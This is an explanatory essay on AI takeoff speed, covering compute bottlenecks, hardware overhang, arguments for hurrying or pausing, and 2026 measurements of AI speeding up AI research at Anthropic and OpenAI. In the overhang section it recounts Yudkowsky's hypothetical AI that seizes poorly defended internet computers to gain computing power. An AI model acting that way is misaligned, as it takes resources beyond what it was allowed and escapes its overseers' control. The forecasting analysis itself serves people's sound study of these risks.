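An elasticity of substitution below 1 between labour and computing power can still allow a large speed-up before research effort reaches its ceiling. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight in the model and start at the same level. Unlimited labour can then at most double research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but can raise it up to sixteenfold if the elasticity is 0.8. How much a computing bottleneck limits an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how high the ceiling is, since a sixteenfold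 increase in effort could still fit many years of research into a short takeoff.

### Training time

The main delay in each round of software improvement is training the new model. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), training a leading model takes about three months. If training could never be made faster, a one-year takeoff would have time for only four generations of models.

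Developers can shorten training, however, by using some of their efficiency gains to finish sooner instead of improving the model. Davidson and Houlden assume that training runs must halve in length each time the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of efficiency. In the worked example with p = 1.2, the pace doubles after every five doublings of A. With retraining, it would double after every six, and a thousandfold improvement would take 25 months instead of 23. Adding retraining to their full model hardly changed its probabilities.

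Training time delays an explosion only slightly if developers can keep shortening it. Ord's version of the objection, that training time has a minimum, is stronger because developers can't keep halving the length of a run forever. Improvements that don't require a new model, such as fine-tuning or better scaffolding, take much less time and could continue between training runs, but they probably can't replace new models indefinitely.

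### Tasks that resist automation

AI research includes writing code, choosing which ideas to pursue, interpreting results and many other tasks. If AI does most of these tasks extremely fast but people still have to do the others, those done by people will soon take up nearly all the time.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. He assumes that tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. With his preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold, but it would be only tenfold if tasks couldn't replace each other at all.

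An explosion in this model requires progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains alone run into the ceiling. Capability gains raise that ceiling, but without efficiency gains they also spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

Tadepalli measured capability by an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the AI completes half the time. He combined the growth of time horizons with data on how long tasks take people, and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part due to growing computing power, he got a return on capability of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), where 1 is again the threshold. Because the return on efficiency is only 1.07, he concludes that a lack of efficiency is more likely to prevent an explosion than tasks that resist automation are.

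Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, and including it could lower the figure. The model also counts AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, which could make the figure too low.

The time-horizon method assumes that long tasks are the hard ones to automate. Some short tasks may also be hard to automate, for example because the law requires a person to approve something. Such a task could slow research considerably without appearing in a test of AI's abilities.

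### Software, chip design and chip production

If software improvements alone can't sustain an explosion, AI could still improve chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips and the processes for making them, or build more chip factories with the help of robots. They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the necessary data. Chip design would come next, because it depends more on knowledge that specialists at other companies pass on in person. Chip production would come last, because it involves physical work, from mining to construction, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

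Software alone could drive an explosion, as could software and chip design together, or all three loops. The table gives their estimates for each case. The last column shows how much the newly added loop could raise effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency, before physical limits stop it.

| Loops involved | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
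|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a model | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Software and chip design | Many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | About 75% | A further 10⁶ times |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | A further 10⁵ times, using only energy captured on Earth |

These probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. The loops with the highest probability of accelerating are also the slowest, which makes it hard to give a single forecast of takeoff speed. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That is a far better return than software offers, but a new chip design is useful only after factories have made many of the chips. In recent years, it would have taken about twelve months to make as many AI chips as already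 existed.

The argument that chip production will accelerate is simple. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, if they don't run out of raw materials. If the robots also improve, doubling their number more than doubles what they can build. However, the first round of building robots and factories takes years.

A software explosion that stalled might start again when better chips arrived, since new hardware also makes new software improvements possible. A forecaster who gives software alone a 50% chance of accelerating should therefore assign much of the other 50% to slower explosions, in which takeoff lasts years instead of months, and only the rest to no explosion.

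### Which of these also affect the time until AGI

Some of these quantities influence both intervals, while others matter only before or only after AGI.

| Quantity | Effect on time until AGI | Effect on takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | Lengthens it | Lengthens it, and may prevent acceleration |
| Duplicated effort (λ below 1) | Reduces the benefit of hiring | Reduces the benefit of running more copies |
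| How well thinking can replace experiments | Small, if staff and chips grow together | Potentially decisive, because AI labour grows much faster than chips |
| Training time | Small compared with decades | Large compared with a year |
| Cognitive tasks that resist automation | Lengthens it | None after AGI, which can do them all |
| Time needed to build chip factories | Lengthens it if chips are scarce | Large if software alone is not enough |
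| How far today's AI is from AGI | Lengthens it | None directly |
| Number and speed of AGI copies | None | Shortens it |
| Distance from AGI to superintelligence | None | Lengthens it |
| Limits of software | None, unless they prevent AGI | Determine when a software explosion ends |

The entry for tasks that resist automation depends on how we define the start of takeoff. Davidson (2023) defines it as the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Under that definition, tasks that resist automation would lengthen takeoff too.

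Slow progress before AGI is evidence of a slow takeoff only if it comes from one of the shared causes, and the pace alone isn't enough to identify the cause. For example, AI efficiency could double every eight years with research effort doubling every sixteen years or every four. In the first case, r is 2, and progress should accelerate once AI does the research. In the second, r is 0.5, and progress should slow down after an initial jump.

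## How a longer wait could make the explosion faster

Chip makers keep improving hardware while AI researchers look for a missing idea. If the idea takes thirty years to find instead of five, its discoverers can run the resulting AI on far better hardware, so a long wait for AGI could lead to a shorter takeoff. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that with such a surplus of hardware, many powerful AI systems will probably exist as soon as one does.

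A better chess program can make up for much slower hardware. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays equally well on an ordinary processor from 1994. Someone who knew how to write Stockfish then wouldn't have needed a supercomputer. Chess programs that use neural networks work less well on slow hardware, so the result may not carry over to today's AI.

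### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Several AI researchers, including Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff, predicted AGI from hardware trends. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarises their reasoning: computers with more processing power than a human brain will be cheap within several decades, somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

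The second step is the weak one, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to program it. Anders Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. This suggested to him that AI might depend on rare ideas that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't make as much progress as a thousand people working for ten years.

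Shulman and Sandberg argued that if hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build AGI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. The AGI will take up most of their computing power, so they won't be able to run many copies, and at first the explosion will go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, hardware will pass the level that AGI needs and keep improving for years. Once the software exists, its owners will immediately be able to run many copies, or faster and larger ones. So an optimist about software should expect an early and gradual explosion, and a pessimist should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion.

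Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so that it rises fourfold in 5 years and 64-fold in 15. If the insight needed for AGI arrives after 15 years instead of 5, the same budget can run 16 times as many AI researchers. Research speeds up by less than that because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent λ accounts for this duplication. If λ is 0.5, research starts 16^0.5 = 4 times as fast.

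In the standard growth equation, more computing power speeds up the whole curve by the same factor. A thousandfold improvement in software that would have taken 23 months takes less than six. But if each doubling of efficiency needs a new generation of AI, and each generation takes at least two months, ten doublings still take at least 20 months. In that case, extra chips help only if developers can also use them to finish training sooner.

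Shulman and Sandberg's early explosion may not be very gradual either. They assumed that the first AGI would need most of the available hardware just to run, but modern AI needs far more computing power to train than to run. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that the finished model could run on about 8, so the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that the hardware used to train AGI could likewise run copies of it once training ended. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In the GPT-4 example, a wait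 that made hardware 16 times better would raise the number of copies from 1,250 to 20,000, but the workforce would be large even without the wait.

### Idle hardware, serial speed and unused data

Yudkowsky had described several kinds of overhang two years earlier, in *Hard takeoff*. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents more machines. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only 10 times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five. This corresponds to a λ of 0.25, so 16 times the hardware in the example above would only double the speed of research.

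Yudkowsky also thought extra hardware could turn a process that was fizzling out into an explosion, just as adding uranium can make a pile critical. This can't happen in the standard equation, because computing power changes the pace of growth but not the exponent p. If each doubling takes longer than the last on a small cluster, the same is true on a large one. Adding uranium, by contrast, raises the pile's multiplication factor, because a smaller share of neutrons escapes from a bigger pile. Yudkowsky's comparison holds only if more computing power also makes each improvement more likely to lead to others. He argued that it would, since every improvement to the code would then apply to 10,000 times as much hardware.

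His second kind of overhang was serial speed, the number of steps a machine can take one after another in a given time. Processors already ran at two billion cycles a second, far faster than neurons fire, and he suspected that a well-designed AI on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. Salamon (2011) likewise argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AGI much faster than human speed. But processor clock speeds have risen little since 2008, and most of the improvement has come from doing more operations in parallel. Serial speed is therefore a reason to expect a fast takeoff whenever AGI arrives, but a longer wait does little to strengthen that reason.

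Yudkowsky briefly mentioned a third kind, which is experimental data that people have gathered but failed to use. The amount of this data does grow during a long wait. An AGI built in 2060 could read thirty more years of experiments than one built in 2030, so it would need to run fewer of its own.

### The case for hurrying

If waiting makes takeoff more sudden, it might be safer to build AGI soon. This was part of Altman's reason in 2023 for calling short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He added that a slower takeoff would give "more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem".

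In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz conceded that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it. But they argued that this combination is harder to get, because the supply of computing power might jump during the wait as a result of a new technology, a sudden inflow of capital or the end of a ban on large training runs. They also argued that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, since researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate in response to what they see. A leading company might therefore do well to use up any overhang now, even though this would bring AGI sooner.

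One reader replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can choose to develop AGI faster, but that helps only if overhang is a large part of the danger.

Another reader, in the discussion of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, was puzzled by the claim that there would be less spare computing power if AGI came soon. Developers in 2023 could have spent far more on computing than they did, so an AGI that arrived that year would have had a large overhang, which they could have used to scale it up at once. The reader thought Altman's argument made sense if AGI depended on one or a few new algorithms, because computing power would then accumulate until somebody found them. But many people who worry about overhang don't expect progress to depend on such sudden insights.

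Altman's plans also seemed to conflict with the argument. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* that this would increase the overhang Altman had warned about. Even one percent of the sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

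In the discussion that followed, Byrnes pointed out that waiting wouldn't speed up takeoff if all work stopped, including chip production, and that reaching AGI sooner doesn't always slow takeoff down. If the next century's technical and economic progress all happened tonight, AGI would arrive tomorrow, and takeoff would be extremely fast. What matters is how much hardware has accumulated by the time the software is ready, not the date itself.

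### Would chips keep improving during a delay?

The argument assumes that hardware keeps improving even while AI does not. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2023) disputes this. If governments stopped large training runs, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Chip makers would then spend less on research and new factories, fewer people would enter the field, and tools for large training runs would improve more slowly. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after the pause as it would have taken without one.

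A critic replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. If Nvidia released three generations of chips in that time, each four times better than the last, hardware would improve 64-fold. If algorithms improved equally fast and companies doubled their spending every year, the first training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger. That figure is much too high for most purposes. Nvidia has usually taken about two years per generation of graphics cards, and if computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows only 2.3-fold in three years. The critic's argument that chips have other buyers is stronger. Video game demand funded much of their early development, and people would go on using existing AI models during a pause.

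AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a company resumes training after a delay. In one, the company quickly catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, so one that jumped straight to a much larger run would waste some of its computing power. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, so a delay would reduce all three.

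AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for similar cases in other fields and answers its title question "No." The LessWrong discussion of that post mentions the land speed record as a partial exception, but the effect didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking the record. The lack of clear precedents makes a full rebound less likely, though few technologies have anything like a stock of chips that a new idea can use immediately.

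### What the recent spending changes

In 2023 developers had trouble getting enough chips, which suggests there was little overhang then. The leading companies already train their models on the largest clusters they can get. According to Lovely, OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025, and the rest of the industry also invested enormous sums in data centres. How the investment boom of 2025 and 2026 affects takeoff depends on what AGI still requires.

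If scaling up current methods is enough to reach AGI, the spending uses up the overhang. Companies use each new chip as soon as they get it, AI improves as the supply of chips grows, and there won't be a large unused stock when AGI arrives. Altman's plan to hurry and his plan to build chips fit together best in this case, although more chips could still make the takeoff itself faster.

If AGI needs a new insight, the same data centres are the overhang. Revenue from today's AI is paying for them, but a very different AI might one day run on them. Their owners could switch many of them from answering customers' questions to doing AI research. The overhang is also growing much faster than Shulman and Sandberg expected. The number of AI chips has recently been doubling about once a year, so a sixteenfold increase takes four years instead of ten, even before counting improvements to each chip.

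An engineer who works on AI chips objected that the chips are designed for particular kinds of neural network and might run a new kind badly. Byrnes answered that a rush to build specialised chips would still increase the number of flexible ones by expanding the whole industry. Spending on chips also can't keep doubling for long, and once it levels off, the overhang will grow only as fast as chips improve.

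### Time to prepare

A delay also gives people time to prepare. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2027*, proposed roughly a decade of slower and more open development. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, the plan aims to give people time to solve alignment, distribute AI's benefits and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. Sandberg had suggested setting up institutions in case of a late breakthrough, but doubted that anyone would maintain them for an event that seemed so unlikely.

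If a ten-year delay to AGI cuts takeoff from twelve months to three, people gain 120 months before AGI and lose nine after it. The delay does net harm only if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 13 months before AGI. If the delay instead cuts takeoff from four years to one, people lose 36 months after AGI, and the delay does net harm if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 3.3 months before AGI.

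Paul Christiano thought that most current safety work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the danger. By that standard, the delay is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, so the argument for hurrying is strongest for people who already expect takeoff to last years. Even so, in a comment quoted under *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, Christiano wrote that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

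### When one cause lengthens both intervals

If AGI comes later and everything else stays the same, overhang makes takeoff faster. But a long wait is also a sign that intelligence is hard to build, in which case getting from AGI to superintelligence will probably take longer too.

Difficulty and overhang can both affect takeoff at the same time. Suppose AGI takes 5 years to find in an easy world and 15 in a hard one, and getting from AGI to superintelligence takes eight times as much work in the hard world. On the hardware available after 5 years, takeoff would last one year in the easy world and eight in the hard one. Suppose also that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and λ is 0.5, so ten more years of hardware progress make takeoff four times faster.

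| World | AGI arrives after | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 years | 1 year |
| Easy, with the search delayed by ten years | 15 years | 3 months |
| Hard | 15 years | 2 years |
| Hard, with the search delayed by ten years | 25 years | 6 months |

Without deliberate delay, the world where AGI is hard to build has both a longer wait and a longer takeoff than the world where it is easy. Delaying the search shortens takeoff in both worlds. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard AGI is should compare the easy world with the hard one. A government deciding whether to pause AI research should compare each world with its delayed version, because a pause doesn't make intelligence harder to build.

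The result depends on the numbers. If hardware doubles every *T* years, an extra wait of *t* years makes takeoff faster by a factor of

2^(λ*t*/*T*)

The hard world has the longer takeoff only if its remaining work is larger by more than this factor. With the values above, the factor is 4 and the work is 8 times larger, so takeoff takes twice as long in the hard world. If the stock of chips doubled every year for a decade, the factor would be 32. Takeoff would then last three months in the hard world and a year in the easy one.

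Factors other than difficulty could also affect both intervals. A war that destroyed chip factories would delay AGI and leave less computing power for the takeoff, while cheap capital could shorten both intervals. A forecaster's assumptions can also link the two estimates. According to Davidson and Houlden, the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* relies heavily on how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Someone who thinks AI research is hard will estimate a longer time for that, and probably a longer time until AGI too.

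The correlation also weakens if finding the right idea and improving on it are different kinds of problem. Byrnes believes the core of intelligence is fairly simple but undiscovered. If he is right, a long search would be evidence only that the idea is hard to find, and the overhang would make an already short takeoff shorter.

### Evidence that would show which effect is larger

Overhang matters more if a method's benefits grow with the hardware available when somebody discovers it. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for the Transformer suggest that they can. Its advantage over the older LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 scale and 352-fold at 2023 scale, so discovering it six years later could have caused a jump more than four times as large. But without the Transformer, companies might not have bought as many chips, which would have made the jump smaller. Researchers could repeat the comparison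 for other methods by running new algorithms on old hardware, as hippke did for chess.

To measure the effect of difficulty, researchers could compare how long AI took to reach skilled human level in many narrow skills, such as board games, translation and programming, with how long it then took to get far beyond that level. If the skills that took longest to reach human level also improved most slowly afterward, that would be evidence that a common cause, such as difficulty, slows both stages. Researchers would have to adjust for hardware, because AI had better chips when it mastered the later skills.

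The price and use of chips just before AGI would be the most direct evidence about overhang. If the leading developers are still competing for every chip and need their largest clusters to run even a few copies of an AGI, it will have little spare capacity to use. If a new method instead reaches human level on a small fraction of one company's chips, an overhang already exists, and its size depends on how much more hardware the company can switch to that method.

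## Whether AI speeds up AI research before AGI arrives

AI well short of AGI can write code, run experiments and look for mistakes, so it may speed up AI research before AGI arrives. If it does, the feedback that is supposed to drive progress after AGI starts earlier, and the time until AGI depends partly on how strong that feedback is. Those who argue for treating the two timescales separately often assume instead that humans will do AI research until somebody builds AGI, and that machines will do it afterwards.

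### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano made the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He agreed that AI able to improve AI would lead to runaway growth, but saw no reason for it to start suddenly. Someone will probably build AI that makes AI research slightly faster, and then AI that makes it significantly faster, before anyone builds AI that makes it radically faster.

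His reason is mostly economic. Many companies want useful AI. If a system could transform the economy in 2035, a worse or more expensive version would be very valuable in 2033, so someone will probably build that version first. AGI could arrive in a world that AI has barely changed only if all the earlier versions were nearly worthless or every company overlooked them.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans didn't change his mind. Evolution selected chimpanzees for having offspring, so it isn't surprising that they are bad at engineering, whereas AI developers select for useful work at every stage. He also doubted that replacing the last human researcher would suddenly speed up progress, since by then people would be adding only modestly to the machines' work. That second argument is less certain, because even a small share of tasks that machines can't yet do can hold back the rest of research.

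Christiano's test for takeoff speed reflects the same idea, because it counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

A claim about takeoff speed is therefore also a claim about the world before AGI. Christiano pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff expect AI to change the world sooner, even though they can sound as if they expect less from it. People who expect a fast takeoff think life could look fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence.

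### Yudkowsky's replies

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems come before stronger ones, but doubted that the weaker ones would matter much or for long. He thought Christiano had too much faith in companies, because investors often ignore a technology until somebody has shown that it works. A valuable intermediate version can therefore be possible for years without anyone building it. He also expected laws and habits to keep early AI out of large parts of the economy, such as housing and medicine, so even quite capable systems might hardly affect world output.

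The point about laws is a better objection to Christiano's test than to his argument. AI could double the speed of AI research without helping anyone build a house. Output figures would not show that speedup, so we have to look at AI research itself to find out whether feedback has started.

Yudkowsky also complained that people tend to pick out the smooth curves afterwards. Some measure of AI will always turn out to have risen steadily, but few people can predict which abilities AI will have at a given value of that measure.

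The two men later looked for a prediction on which they clearly differed, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached it in July 2025. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is weak evidence, and it concerns how fast AI improved at mathematics, not whether AI was speeding up AI research.

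### Davidson's model of the feedback

Tom Davidson's 2023 model turns Christiano's picture into a calculation. Its main loop works like this:

1. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A run of 10²⁶ operations with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10²⁷.
2. Training AGI takes a certain amount of effective compute, 10³⁶ in his median assumption. Training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks takes less, by a factor of about 10,000.
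3. As the largest training run grows from the lower figure to the higher one, the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 20% to 100%.
4. AI that can do more tasks adds to the output of the economy and speeds up research on chips and software. The tasks that people still do hold back the rest.
5. Better chips, better software and higher spending make the next training run larger, which leads back to step 3.

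The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research runs for years before AGI, and there is no single moment when one process replaces the other. Davidson's median estimate is that the loop takes about three years to raise effective compute by a factor of 10,000.

A much simpler version shows how the two intervals depend on the same inputs. Suppose that AGI needs 10¹² times today's effective compute, and that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by one and a third orders of magnitude a year because AI is helping.

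| Assumption | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, with a gap of 10⁴ between 20% and 100% | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| All growth is 50% faster | 10.7 | 2 | 12.7 |
| The gap is 10⁶ | 12 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| AGI needs a hundred times more effective compute | 20 | 3 | 23 |

Faster growth shortens both the time until AGI and the takeoff. A wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier. Raising the requirement for AGI delays AGI without changing the length of takeoff, at least in this version of the model. In Davidson's full model, a higher requirement usually slows takeoff too, because companies can't keep increasing their spending quickly for decades.

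Davidson had to assume how much AI would help with research. By the autumn of 2026, researchers could try to measure it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's online summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

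METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The public evidence is mainly that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

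Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

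Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks were also nearing the maximum, and those benchmarks contain only tasks with clear answers. METR added that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

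Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters more for takeoff than the factor of two, but the public cannot verify it.

The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

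### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

AI improves partly because of better algorithms and partly because of more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power still grows at the old rate. To double the total, algorithms must then improve three times as fast:

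0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up would currently take about ten times as much labour. She compares this to putting every Anthropic researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

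Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times, which seems to fit Cotra's figure well. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour if labour supplied two thirds of research effort, and 27 times as much if it supplied one third. Staff reports are also a poor check. In May, METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the company's staff survey, partly because previous research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

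The calculation is still useful for thinking about takeoff, because AGI would be limited by the same shortage of chips. On Cotra's assumptions, a hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast and total progress 5.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is a large acceleration, but much smaller than the increase in labour might suggest.

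### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that automated research is a plausible cause.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The company was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

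At the start of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, whereas Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. The company's statement is a forecast, so it doesn't confirm METR's measurement, but it carries some weight because Anthropic's managers have seen the data they redacted.

### Long tasks and good judgement

METR's tests of public models are easier to interpret, although they measure abilities rather than the speed of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours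 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Success on long, checkable tasks probably overstates how much of research AI can take over. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon automated 60% of the work that only people could do before. An increase from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings, which would leave people with 0.4^4.75, or just over 1%, of the work that only they could do in March 2025. That is hard to reconcile with what METR found inside Anthropic.

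Choosing what to work on is a different skill. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, AI has become very good at reproducing research that others have chosen and completed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which models repeat the computations behind published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

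### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines a record of 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

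That doesn't mean research at OpenAI became seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could use the human research and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the sudden drop is a small example of overhang, and it could have happened without any help from AI.

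Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes current models useful. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two broad indices of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. The gap is a recent example of Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint that nobody knows how to translate a given fall in loss into abilities.

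### Could something else explain the acceleration?

A similar doubt applies to the Anthropic data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated) points out that OpenAI's scores on the general capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

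The explanation from nostalgebraist fits several facts. METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers, and METR thought that other causes had contributed in late 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning work best. But the explanation doesn't account for METR's judgement that AI is the main cause *now*, and the reasons for that judgement are redacted.

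Part of the acceleration could also be a single jump. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, during the period METR studied. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the scores quite well. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show one jump with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

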